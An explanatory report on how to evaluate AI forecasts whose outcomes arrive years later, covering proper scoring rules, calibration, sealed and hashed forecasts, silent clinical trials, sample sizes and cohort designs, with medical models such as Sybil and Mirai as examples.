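# Evaluating AI predictions whose ground truth arrives only years later

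## What it means to check a prediction that only time can settle

Some predictions by artificial intelligence (AI) systems concern events years ahead, and even experts cannot tell at the time whether they are right. Evaluating such a prediction means recording it, waiting until the event happens or the time for it runs out, and comparing the prediction with the outcome. Medical statisticians have long tested risk scores for heart disease and cancer this way. The same method applies, with adjustments, to a language model's forecast of an election or of the fate of a research idea.

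Sybil, a deep-learning model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two hospitals, uses a single low-dose CT scan of the chest to estimate the probability of lung cancer within one year, two years and so on up to six. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers develop an AI model that can detect future lung cancer*, the team tested it on scans without discernible signs of cancer. Jeremy Wohlwend, one of the developers, recalled that the humans "couldn't quite see where the cancer was". Suppose a radiologist calls such a scan normal and Sybil estimates a six-year risk of 20%. Other radiologists cannot confirm that figure, however many are asked. After six years, anyone who has kept track of the patient will know whether they were diagnosed with lung cancer.

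### Claims with an answer now, later or never

Ground truth is what happened or is the case. Sometimes it is already recorded, even for claims that no expert can judge. Deep networks, for example, can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists do not learn to do, and anybody can check the answer against the patient's record. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which 26 ophthalmologists saw 100 pairs of these photographs, each with one from a man and one from a woman, and tried to pick the man's. They got 51.6% right, and 31 people who had never worked with such images got 52.0%, both about what guessing would give.

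The researchers then trained a small network of their own, looked at maps of the image regions that most influenced its output, and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. Men, for instance, had longer and more branched blood vessels. After about 15 minutes of learning these signs, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the novices 66.2%. The researchers could do each round of this work because they already had the answers. If the question had been who would have a stroke within six years, each round would have needed a six-year wait or records old enough to contain the outcome.

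Other claims will never get an answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that predicts reoffending: if the court jails the suspect, nobody can find out what the suspect would have done at liberty. (For cases without ground truth they search for contradictions among a model's own answers, which proves that at least one answer is wrong but not which.)

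The outcomes Sybil forecasts are eventually recorded. Each record is a delayed label, one that becomes available some time after the prediction it belongs to. Experts are no more help here than they were with the retinas, but this time the answer arrives later. Even then, the record shows only whether the patient developed cancer, and nobody can observe the 20% probability itself. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) make the same point about clinical risk models in general in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. One patient's outcome therefore cannot show that 20% was the right figure, though the outcomes of a few hundred patients can come close.

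### Judging forecasts without knowing how they arose

Between 1972 and 1976, a weather forecaster in Chicago issued 2,820 twelve-hour probability forecasts. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) reproduces the tally. When the forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the probability for each group closely matches how often the event occurred. This check doesn't require knowing which instruments the forecaster consulted or how much of the forecasting was habit.

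The statistician Philip Dawid turned this into the prequential principle (from "predictive" and "sequential"). According to *Prequential probability* (2009), a test of a forecaster should use only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the strategy that produced the forecasts. This suits neural networks well. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* notes that it is unclear which image features Sybil has captured, but evaluators can still score its forecasts. Riley and colleagues prescribe the same minimum steps for a regression equation that anyone can read and for a black-box model available only through its developers' server.

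A model's track record applies only to forecasts like the ones scored. Sybil's output, for example, is sensitive to the thickness of the scan slices and to the filter that turns raw scanner data into an image. An evaluator who understood why the model works might be able to tell which settings matter. Without that understanding, the evaluator has to collect a new track record when the settings change.

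### What waiting costs

Riley and colleagues consider high-quality data easier to get from a prospective study, which enrols people and then follows them, but they warn that such a study can be slow and expensive. A University of Illinois study of Sybil, for example, is due to enrol 2,500 people aged 50 to 80, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *LUNG-07*. The registry entry, as reproduced in Syfrah (2026), gives a start date of February 2026, and the investigators estimate that the study will finish in February 2038.

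Few AI models stay in use for twelve years, so a model may be replaced before its long-term forecasts can be checked. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4 and illustrated their method with the question of whether Argentina would win the 2026 football World Cup. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with newer models long before the final. The accuracy of an old model's forecasts is evidence about its successor only if the two are alike in whatever made the forecasts good, which is hard to establish without understanding the models.

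An unchanged model can also become less accurate because the world changes. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe models that predict whether in vitro fertilisation will lead to a live birth. Over about ten years, European clinics came under pressure to transfer fewer embryos at a time, and better freezing techniques led them to store more for later. A model that gave the right probabilities for earlier couples may therefore give the wrong ones for later couples.

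A patient who gets a high score from Sybil today cannot wait six years to see whether cancer develops before deciding what to do. Florian Fintelmann, a radiologist on the Sybil team, told MIT News that five-year survival is close to 70% when doctors find lung cancer early and just short of 10% when they find it late.

### The Brier score, and why it rewards honesty

A probability forecast gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not.

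The squaring matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event 70% likely and wonders what to announce. If 70% is correct, announcing 0.7 costs 0.21 on average, announcing 0.9 costs 0.25, and announcing certainty costs 0.30. In general, when the true probability is *p* and the forecaster announces *q*, the expected cost is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

and the last term vanishes only when *q* equals *p*. Now drop the square and penalise the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Announcing 0.7 then costs 0.42 on average and announcing certainty costs 0.30, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating. The same thing happens with no forecaster's intentions involved: developers who pick whichever model has the smallest plain distance will tend to pick one that exaggerates.

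Statisticians call a score proper if, on average, no other probabilities score better than the correct ones. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) write in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that such a score "cannot be fooled". The Brier score meets a stricter standard, because only the correct probabilities achieve the lowest average score.

The forecaster cannot change the term *p*(1 − *p*), so raw Brier scores are awkward to compare and mean little without the score of a constant forecast beside them. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, Van Dalen (2026) calculates that giving everybody the average risk scores 0.25 if half the people have the event, but 0.09 if one in ten does. Riley and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.059 for a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack and 0.22 for a model of breast cancer recurrence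 within five years. Most of that gap comes from how common the events are. About 6% of the patients in the heart attack model's development data died, whereas 299 of the 686 patients used to test the breast cancer model had the event.

### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that have the event above cases that do not. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen person who has the event than to a randomly chosen person who does not. For example, suppose two patients who develop cancer had forecasts of 0.6 and 0.3, and three who stay healthy had 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who develops cancer with one who stays healthy. The model ranks five of these pairs correctly (the exception is 0.3 against 0.4), so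 its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The ophthalmologists' test applied this definition directly, using photographs from one man and one woman at a time, so their 65.9% after training is roughly comparable to the AUC of 0.73 that the researchers' own small network reached. A network that other researchers had trained on nearly 1.8 million images reached 0.97. In *Sybil*, Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues report that their model's one-year AUCs were between 0.86 and 0.94 on three sets of patients. Over the full six years, its concordance index, a version of the AUC that accounts for when each cancer appears, was between 0.75 and 0.81.

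There is no fixed AUC that a model should reach, because the scan doesn't contain everything that determines a patient's future. Van Dalen simulated 100,000 people, gave each an exactly correct risk, and drew the outcomes from those risks. The AUC was 0.67 when the risks formed a bell curve around 50%, and 0.93 when most were close to 0 or 100%. Van Dalen infers that a model with an AUC above 0.67 in the bell-curve population must have its risks wrong. That seems right only for models using the same information. A model that also had a useful blood test, for example, could spread the patients' risks further apart and rank patients better while still giving correct probabilities.

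Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of 100 cases given 20%, about 20 should have the event. A model can rank perfectly and fail at this completely. Take ten people, two of whom fall ill, and three ways of forecasting for them. (In the AUC a tie counts as half a pair.)

| Forecasts | AUC | Average forecast (actual rate 20%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
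| 90% for the two who fall ill, 80% for the other eight | 1.00 | 82% | 0.514 |
| 20% for everybody | 0.50 | 20% | 0.160 |
| 50% for four people, including the two who fall ill, and 0% for the other six | 0.88 | 20% | 0.100 |

The forecast that ranks people perfectly has the worst Brier score, far worse than a forecast that gives everyone the same probability. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a real model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold that doctors often use for advanced surgery.

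Less extreme errors do harm too. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a test of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

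Agreement on average, as in the table's third column, is the weakest form of calibration, since errors at high and low predicted risks can cancel out. Checking calibration across the whole range takes many cases. One suggested minimum is 200 people with the event and 200 without, which means following about 10,000 people if 2% develop the disease within the horizon. Good calibration in one setting also doesn't guarantee good calibration in another. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* applied Sybil to hospital patients who already had lung nodules. Sybil's one-year AUC was 0.666, and its predicted risks were too low for the low-risk nodules and too high for the high-risk ones.

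### The order of the work

Evaluators first define what counts as the event, the moment after which no information may enter the forecast (time zero), and how long after time zero the event may still count (the horizon). They then seal the forecasts, storing them with proof of date and content so that nobody can alter them later. Next they choose the cases, either by enrolling people and following them or by using stored records. Finally, they score the forecasts, usually with some outcomes still missing.

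When a model scores well, evaluators have to find out why. The model may have received information about the outcome that was not available at time zero, which is called leakage. Or it may rely on a shortcut feature, a signal that was legitimately available and predicts the outcome in the test data but is not what users think the prediction is based on. The make of the scanner could be one, if sicker patients went to a hospital that used a particular make. Until the prediction period ends, evaluators use whatever early evidence exists. They also have to allow for people acting on the forecasts, since a patient who is treated because of a high score may never develop the cancer it predicted. Finally, they decide what conclusion the result supports, such as that the model ranked one hospital's patients well or that a doctor elsewhere can act on its probabilities.

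## Writing the prediction down so that the outcome can settle it

If a prediction is worded too vaguely, no outcome can show that it was wrong. Suppose a scan model reports that a patient has "an elevated risk of lung cancer in the coming years". The developers can count a tumour found nine years later as a success, and if none is ever found, they can say that an elevated risk is not a certainty. The same problem arises if a language model predicts that tandem solar panels, which stack a second light-absorbing layer on ordinary silicon, "will mature around the end of the decade". A laboratory record for a fingernail-sized cell or a pilot sale to one customer could count as maturity, and "around" could stretch to 2033.

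Stricter versions leave less room for dispute. The scan model could give a 12% chance that a pathologist will confirm lung cancer within six years of the scan. The language model could give a 35% chance that, by 31 December 2031, one of three named laboratories will certify a tandem panel of at least one square metre that turns 30% of sunlight into electricity. One outcome can't show that a probability was wrong, so a protocol has to cover many forecasts made under the same rules. Here is a possible protocol for each model.

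| | Scan model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible cases | Everyone aged 50 to 80 who has a low-dose chest CT at either of two hospitals in 2027 and has never had lung cancer | 1,000 claims, 50 about each of 20 technologies, all written from a published template before the model runs |
| Time zero | The moment the scanner stores the images | Noon on 1 March 2027 |
| Inputs allowed | The images only, with slice thickness and filter in a stated range | The claim, fixed instructions, and saved copies of web pages from before time zero |
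| Event | A first lung cancer, confirmed by a pathologist | A certificate from a named laboratory that the technology has reached the stated level |
| Horizon | Six years from each person's scan | 31 December 2031 |
| Judges | Two pathologists, and a third if they disagree | Two engineers, and a third if they disagree |
| Form of the answer | Six probabilities, for cancer within one year, two years and so on | One probability, the median of five runs |
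| Baseline to beat | A formula using age and smoking history | The share of similar past claims that came true |
| Main analysis | Brier score at six years against the baseline's, plus a calibration curve | Brier score against the baseline's, with error margins that allow for related claims |

### Where a protocol can go wrong

The list of cases has to be complete before the model runs, because anyone who can add cases later can keep adding them until some succeed. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a test of software designed to spot growing research topics early. The researchers freeze the list of candidate topics on 30 June of each year, and the software has to select exactly twenty. Using a template for the claims, as in the language model's protocol, also limits how much their wording can hint at the answers.

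It is easy to blur the time at which a prediction is made. Vaid, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning to Predict Mortality and Critical Events*, predicted which covid-19 patients in five New York hospitals would die or become critically ill within 3, 5, 7 or 10 days of admission. Laboratory results were slow to arrive during the pandemic, so the researchers used the first value in a 36-hour window as the admission value. That window is half as long as the shortest horizon. Some patients may already have been getting worse when staff drew their blood, and a doctor running the model at admission would not have had the result. The model's AUC for deaths within three days was 0.88 at the four hospitals that had supplied no training data, but for some patients the forecast may have been made a day or more after admission.

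The event should also depend as little as possible on anyone's choices. In *The silent trial*, researchers tested a model that looks for obstructed kidneys in ultrasound images and counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery. They acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on the patient's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and the guidelines of the day. If the model correctly flagged an obstructed kidney but the patient refused surgery, the prediction would count as a false alarm. The scan protocol avoids this problem by requiring a pathologist's finding, but it needs a rule for people who die of something else first.

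The right baseline depends on who or what could have made the forecast anyway. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* uses the success rate among all the candidates the software chose from. If 60% of those topics grew, for example, twelve successes out of twenty would be no better than picking at random. In medicine, the natural comparison is often with a doctor. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* compared a model with blood specialists who estimated the results of the same genetic tests in advance. The model's AUC was 0.77, against 0.78 for the doctors who had ordered the tests and 0.72 for doctors not involved in the case.

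Evaluators often compare language models with a crowd of human forecasters, but the model may be able to see the crowd's forecast. Many benchmarks take their questions from prediction markets, where the price of a contract serves as a probability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model can match the crowd by copying the price. It proposes measuring how much better the model forecasts than the crowd, which would let evaluators openly give the model past prices.

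Models sometimes fail to answer, as when a language model declines a question or a scan is too blurred to process. If evaluators drop those cases, a model can improve its average by skipping the hard ones. Evaluators can instead enter the baseline's probability for every skipped case, so that skipping gains nothing over the baseline.

Evaluators also need to choose the analysis in advance, because changing it can make the same forecasts look better or worse. A common calibration check sorts patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and compares each group's average prediction with its event rate. Riley and colleagues show that this check can hide errors, using the model of death after a heart attack. Nine of the ten groups had predictions below 20%, and the tenth averaged about 40%, so the plot gave no information about higher predictions, where the model overestimated risk most. They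 recommend a smooth curve fitted to all the individual data, since researchers can change the number of groups until the plot looks good. They also want doctors and patients to help choose any treatment threshold before the analysis begins.

### Sealing the forecasts

Even with a protocol, someone could change a forecast once the outcome is known. To prevent that, evaluators first freeze everything that produced the forecasts: the model version, its settings, the prompts and the inputs. Evaluators can't keep a copy of a model that runs on a company's servers, and the company may alter or retire it, but they can still store the complete output with the version name and the time.

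The evaluators then compute a cryptographic hash of the forecast file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Publishing the string therefore commits the evaluators to their forecasts without revealing them.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) is a contest in which AIs forecast the answers to questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Before the deadline, each AI submits a hash of its probabilities combined with a secret 32-byte number called a salt. After the deadline, it reveals the probabilities and the salt. A program on a blockchain, a public ledger shared among many computers, recomputes the hash and records the forecasts if it matches. The AIs can't copy one another, because nobody sees any probabilities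 until all of them have committed. Without the salt, a rival could uncover a forecast on a single question by hashing all 10,001 possible answers, since each probability is a whole number from 0 to 10,000.

A hash alone still leaves an easy way to cheat. Ten yes-or-no events can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Someone could write a file for each, publish all 1,024 hashes in scattered places, and after the events reveal only the file whose predictions were all correct. The hash and its date would be genuine. Twenty events would require about a million files, which a computer can easily generate. A less deliberate version is probably more common, in which a company seals forecasts from thirty versions of its model and later publishes the best.

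Catching this requires a public registry that lists every sealed set of forecasts before the outcomes exist, with the forecaster's name, the model version, the protocol and the date for revealing the file. Readers can then count the sets and treat any that stay sealed as failures. The registry has to check identities, or one person could enter under many names. Medical registries already do part of this. For example, the entry for the University of Illinois study of Sybil will let readers in 2038 notice if no results appear, although it doesn't contain the forecasts for individual patients. In forecasting, *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* found only one academic case of people later publishing a verdict on their own lists, and none in commercial or public foresight.

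Even a registered hash can't prove that the named model produced the forecasts, since someone could have edited them before registering the hash. If the frozen model still exists, an outsider can check this by rerunning it on the stored inputs. If the model won't be kept, an independent party has to run it the first time.

### Running a clinical model in silence

Hospitals can record forecasts in a similar way during a silent trial, in which a model runs on live patients while staff can't see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent trial as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that doesn't affect patient care or the institution's operations. Hiding the output keeps the forecast from changing the treatment. The trial also shows how the model performs on records as they arrive, some late or incomplete. *Generating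 Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* adds that a hospital can use the trial to estimate how many alerts its staff would receive.

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a silent trial from May to July 2025. The system searches doctors' notes for signs of six harmful immune reactions, such as inflammation of the heart or lungs. It processed 884 notes in near-real time and produced 31,824 labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of real cases it caught, was 0.76 out of 1. It matched human reviewers on severity in 62% of the notes. Performance was lower than on older records, which the researchers attribute to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients. Reviewers could check the system's output without waiting because it looks for reactions that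 the notes already describe.

A forecasting model's silent period has to be longer than its forecast horizon. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted, on admission, how long children with heart conditions would stay in hospital. It ran silently for 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024, and most of the outcomes would have been known within weeks. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model with a longer horizon. Every morning at Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch university hospital, it estimates the risk that each cardiology outpatient due that day will have an unplanned hospital stay or die within two years. The paper's results come from older records.

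Associate Professor McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance for silent trials, argues in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that these trials should become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

### Judges who don't know the forecast

A pathologist who knows that the model gave a patient a 60% risk may look harder at an ambiguous tissue sample than one who knows it gave 2%. An engineer who knows that a language model assigned a high probability to its forecast may accept a doubtful certificate. To prevent this, evaluators remove the forecasts from the files they give to the judges. Each judge decides alone, and the evaluators report how often the judges disagreed.

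The judges also need a rule for cases that nobody can settle, for instance because a named laboratory has closed. They should apply this rule, too, without seeing the forecasts. Otherwise evaluators could drop the questions on which the model did worst by calling them unclear.

Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) go further in *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for assessing studies of medical prediction models, and ask whether the people who determined the outcomes did so without knowing any of the information the model used. For lung cancer this is only partly possible. A panel of pathologists can examine tissue without seeing the scans, but it gets tissue only from patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy, usually after seeing the scans. Blinding the panel doesn't help detect cancer in patients who never had a biopsy.

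### What the medical guidelines ask for

Medical researchers have put many of these requirements into two checklists. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, has 27 main items that papers on prediction models should report. They include the exact outcome and horizon, how and when the researchers assessed the outcome, any blinding, the reason for the sample size, and the handling of missing data. Papers should also say where readers can find the protocol and the study's registration. But TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for reporting, so a study with no protocol or registration can satisfy those two items by saying so.

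PROBAST+AI is for deciding whether to believe the result. Its 18 questions about the evaluation of a model include whether the inputs would be available at the time of use, whether the researchers defined the outcome in the same way for everyone, whether the time between inputs and outcome was appropriate, and whether test data had leaked into training. Another is whether the test data were free of corrections for rare events. Developers sometimes add copies of the few cancer cases until they make up half of the training data. If evaluators test the model on data altered in the same way, a disease that affects 2% of people will appear to affect 50%, and the calibration results will be meaningless.

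Neither checklist includes an item on sealed forecasts. Even when a study does well on both, readers may still have to trust that nobody changed a prediction or left out an unsuccessful model.

### How many forecasts are enough

Moons and colleagues cite small samples as one reason reviewers have rated so many studies of AI prediction models at high risk of bias. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large data set. They concluded that a test needs at least 100 people who have the event, and ideally 200 or more.

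Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point. They simulated 100 tests of a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each test had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. They drew the outcomes from the model's own probabilities, so the model was perfectly calibrated by construction. Yet among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate of deterioration ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests.

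Riley and colleagues calculated that evaluating this model would take at least 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorate. Estimating the AUC would take only 347. The larger sample is needed to estimate the calibration slope, which shows whether a model's predictions are too extreme or too cautious. If 5% of the patients are likely to have missing data, evaluators would need to recruit 999. No simple formula is available when the outcome is years away and some people will drop out, so Riley and colleagues suggest simulating the whole study at several sizes.

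These calculations treat each patient's outcome as independent of the others. The outcomes of the 1,000 technology claims in the language model's protocol are not independent, since a shortage of one raw material could make dozens of solar claims fail together. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of forecasts in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. With 20 clusters of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 1,000 forecasts then carry as much information as 1,000/5.9, or about 170, independent ones. If the true rate is 20%, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/170), or about 3.1 percentage points, where 1,000 independent forecasts would give 1.3. Suppose the model's average forecast is 25% and 20% of the claims come true.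 With independent outcomes, the gap of 5 points would be almost four standard errors, which is strong evidence that the model overestimates. With clustered outcomes it is only 1.6, which could easily be chance.

A correlation of 0.1 may be too low, because claims that a panel will reach 30% efficiency and that it will reach 31% are nearly the same. At a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 forecasts would be worth about 39 independent ones. The same caution applies to the 31,824 labels in the trial of the immune-reaction system, which came from 884 notes with 36 labels each.

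Writing more claims about the same 20 technologies would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.1 any number of them would be equivalent to at most 20/0.1 = 200 independent forecasts. Spreading the 1,000 claims over 100 technologies, ten for each, would lower the design effect to 1.9 and make them equivalent to about 526 independent forecasts.

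## Choosing the cases: following new ones, reopening stored ones, or splitting old records by date

Enrolment under the scan model's protocol runs throughout 2027, so the six-year results will not be complete until the end of 2033. Evaluators who can't wait that long need cases whose outcomes already exist, and they have to show that those outcomes influenced neither the model nor the choice of cases. Cases usually come from one of four sources.

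| Design | Wait for a six-year result | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective cohort: enrol people now, seal the forecasts and follow everyone | Six years plus enrolment | No outcome existed when the model ran | The model may be obsolete by the end |
| Stored cohort: run a new model on scans or samples that staff collected years ago from a defined group | Weeks or months | Nobody knew the outcomes when collecting the inputs | The outcomes exist, so they could have reached the model |
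| Date split: train on records up to a certain date and test on later ones | Weeks or months | The test period comes after the training period, as it would in use | The latest cases have the shortest follow-up |
| Random split: shuffle one set of records and hold some back for the test | Weeks or months | The model did not train on the test cases | Training and test records share the same hospitals, years and recording habits |

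### Following new cases

A prospective cohort protects best against leakage, but few researchers use one when outcomes take years to arrive. *Group testing can improve the cost-efficiency of prospective-retrospective biomarker studies* cites the risk of obsolescence as a drawback of fully prospective studies of biomarkers (measurements such as the level of a protein in the blood).

Shorter forecasts are easier to test this way. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a study of Mirai, an MIT model that estimates breast cancer risk from a mammogram. Mirai scored each screening mammogram immediately after staff took it. The researchers had already set the threshold for high risk at the top tenth of scores from 114,229 older local mammograms. On some days they used the scores to choose patients for the study, and on the others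 neither patients nor radiologists learned whom the model had flagged. The forecasts were prospective but covered only one year.

Prospective testing also raises an ethical problem. If a model of unknown accuracy gives a patient a high score, the researchers have to decide whether to tell the patient. Doing so may lead to unnecessary treatment, or to extra tests that find cancers doctors would otherwise have missed, which makes the model look better than it is.

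### Reopening a stored cohort

In 2008 cancer researchers proposed PRoBE (prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation), a design for biomarker studies that avoids both the wait and the ethical problem.

The researchers first define who would get the test in practice and enrol a representative group of them. Staff take and freeze blood from everyone in the same way, before anyone knows who will fall ill. The researchers then follow the whole group, determine everyone's outcome by the same procedure, and only then randomly select cases, who developed the disease, and controls, who did not. The laboratory tests their samples without knowing which came from cases. The researchers must have fixed the test in advance, including any formula that combines several measurements, and the minimum performance they would accept. For ovarian cancer screening, one suggested minimum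 was to detect 20% of invasive cancers at least a year before diagnosis while wrongly flagging at most 2% of women without the disease.

A cheaper method is to compare patients at a cancer clinic with donors at a blood donation centre. But the two places may process blood differently, and the patients may be more stressed or take more medicines. A test could pick up any of these differences instead of the cancer. The patients may also have unusually advanced disease and the donors unusually good health, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart than the people a doctor would test.

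AI evaluators can use the same design with stored scans in place of frozen blood. They can run a model built in 2026 on a scan from 2015, then check a cancer registry for what happened to the patient by 2021. Evaluators can test each new model on the same scans as soon as developers release it, so it doesn't become obsolete while they wait for outcomes. Scans can also be reused any number of times, unlike blood samples, which run out after enough tests.

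A large American screening trial known as PLCO had stored blood from women who later developed ovarian cancer. Researchers could therefore test many biomarkers without recruiting a new cohort for each one and following it for years. *Ovarian cancer screening* reports that they tested 35 of the most promising biomarkers on samples from 118 of these women, taken within six months before diagnosis, and from 951 controls of similar age. The best was CA125, which doctors already used. It detected 86% of the cancers, and the runner-up detected 73%. All the markers did worse on samples taken more than six months before diagnosis. *A framework for evaluating biomarkers for early detection* describes a test of five formulas, each combining six to eight markers, on samples from the same trial. None improved on CA125 alone.

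Not every archive of specimens or scans is suitable. *Statistical challenges in the development and evaluation of marker-based clinical tests* recommends specimens from clinical trials, prospective cohorts and well-monitored registries, where staff are most likely to have collected samples in a standard way and kept reliable records. Simon, Paik and Hayes (2009), in *Use of Archived Specimens in Evaluation of Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers*, call studies that use such specimens "prospective–retrospective", but still regard a fully prospective randomised trial as the gold standard for showing that a marker is medically useful.

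A stored cohort is a fair test only if its outcomes have not influenced the model. They can do so through the training data, but also through the developers' choices. If a company tries twenty versions of its model on the cohort and keeps the one with the best score, it has used the outcomes to select the model, even though no version trained on them. One safeguard is for an independent party to hold the outcomes, run each model once and release only the final score.

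Public banks are hard to protect in this way. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* used a publicly available Swedish set of mammograms from 2008 to 2016, with diagnoses up to seven years later. Other researchers can easily repeat the test, but developers can also train on the same images. The problem is worse for language models, because their training text may include news reports of the events they are asked to predict in a backtest.

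### Reading only part of the cohort

Running a model on every stored scan can be expensive, especially when most of the people never develop the disease. Suppose a bank holds one scan from each of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom developed cancer within the horizon. In a nested case-control study, evaluators could run the model on the scans of all 1,000 cases and of 1,000 controls chosen at random from the other 99,000 people, for a total of 2,000 scans instead of 100,000.

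Half the people in this sample have cancer, although the rate in the cohort is 1%, which would spoil a calibration check just as duplicated cancer cases do. To correct this, evaluators give each control a weight of 99,000/1,000 = 99, because each represents 99 people without cancer. The weighted rate is

1,000 / (1,000 + 99 × 1,000) = 1%

The weights are just as important for calculating the share of flagged people who have cancer. If a model flags 600 cases and 100 controls, 86% of the flagged people in the sample have cancer. But those 100 controls represent 9,900 people in the full cohort, so the true figure is 600/10,500, or 5.7%. Calibration and the Brier score need the same correction. The AUC doesn't need it, because it compares cases with controls, and a random sample of controls represents all of them.

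Reading fewer scans makes the results less precise. If the model flags only five controls, evaluators estimate that it wrongly flags 5 × 99 = 495 people in the cohort. Another random sample could easily have contained three flagged controls or eight, giving an estimate of 297 or 792.

In a case-cohort study, evaluators choose the comparison group without regard to the outcome. They draw a random subcohort from everyone enrolled, then add all the cases from outside it. The ASCO Post's *Extended Performance of an Image-Based Short-Term Risk Model for Predicting Breast Cancer* describes one such study in Sweden. The full cohort had 66,814 women, 2,028 of whom developed breast cancer, and the subcohort had 8,604 women, including 206 of the cases. Adding the other 1,822 cases brings the total to 10,426 women, less than a sixth of the cohort. About 19% of them have cancer, compared with 3% of the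 full cohort, so each woman without cancer needs a weight of about 7.7 to make the sample representative. Researchers can reuse the subcohort to study another disease.

Some researchers match controls to cases, for example by choosing women of the same age. The matched controls no longer represent everyone without cancer, so the simple weights don't work. After matching on age, evaluators also can't measure how much age contributes to a forecast, because the two groups no longer differ in age.

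Weighting is also impossible if nobody knows how the sample relates to a wider population. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* tested a model on 16,894 mammograms, 23.7% of which came from women diagnosed with cancer within five years, far above the rate in ordinary screening. Of the 4,002 mammograms in the cancer group, 1,718 dated from the time of diagnosis. A high score on one of those means the model detected an existing cancer, which is easier than predicting a future one. The model's AUC was 0.90 for one-year risk and 0.78 for four-year risk.

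### What stored mammograms and CT scans have shown

*Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026) avoided these sampling problems by using nearly everyone screened at two sites of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The researchers ran four models (Mirai, one from Google, one from iCAD and one from ScreenPoint Medical) on 112,621 negative mammograms from 2014 to 2017. Over the next five years, 1,225 of the women, or 1.1%, developed breast cancer. The models' AUCs were 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.65. These differ enough for the choice of model to matter, but a hospital can't use the paper to make that choice because the researchers had agreed with the companies not to reveal which model got which score.

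The models differed more among the women with the highest scores. The top 4% of scores included 241 of the 1,225 future cancers for the best model and 128 for the worst. Even with the best model, only about one in 19 of these women developed cancer within five years. The worst model's performance also varied with the equipment, with an AUC of 0.68 on mammograms from GE machines and 0.62 on those from Philips machines.

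This was a stored cohort, so none of the forecasts was prospective. The researchers ran the models on their own computers and gave the companies no access to the data, so the companies couldn't adjust their models to improve the results. A model could still have trained on some of the same mammograms earlier, through another collection. For Mirai the risk is small, since its developers trained it on about 210,000 mammograms from a hospital in Boston. The results also don't apply to everyone who attends screening, because the researchers excluded 17% of the original mammograms, mostly ones with non-standard views that the models couldn't process.

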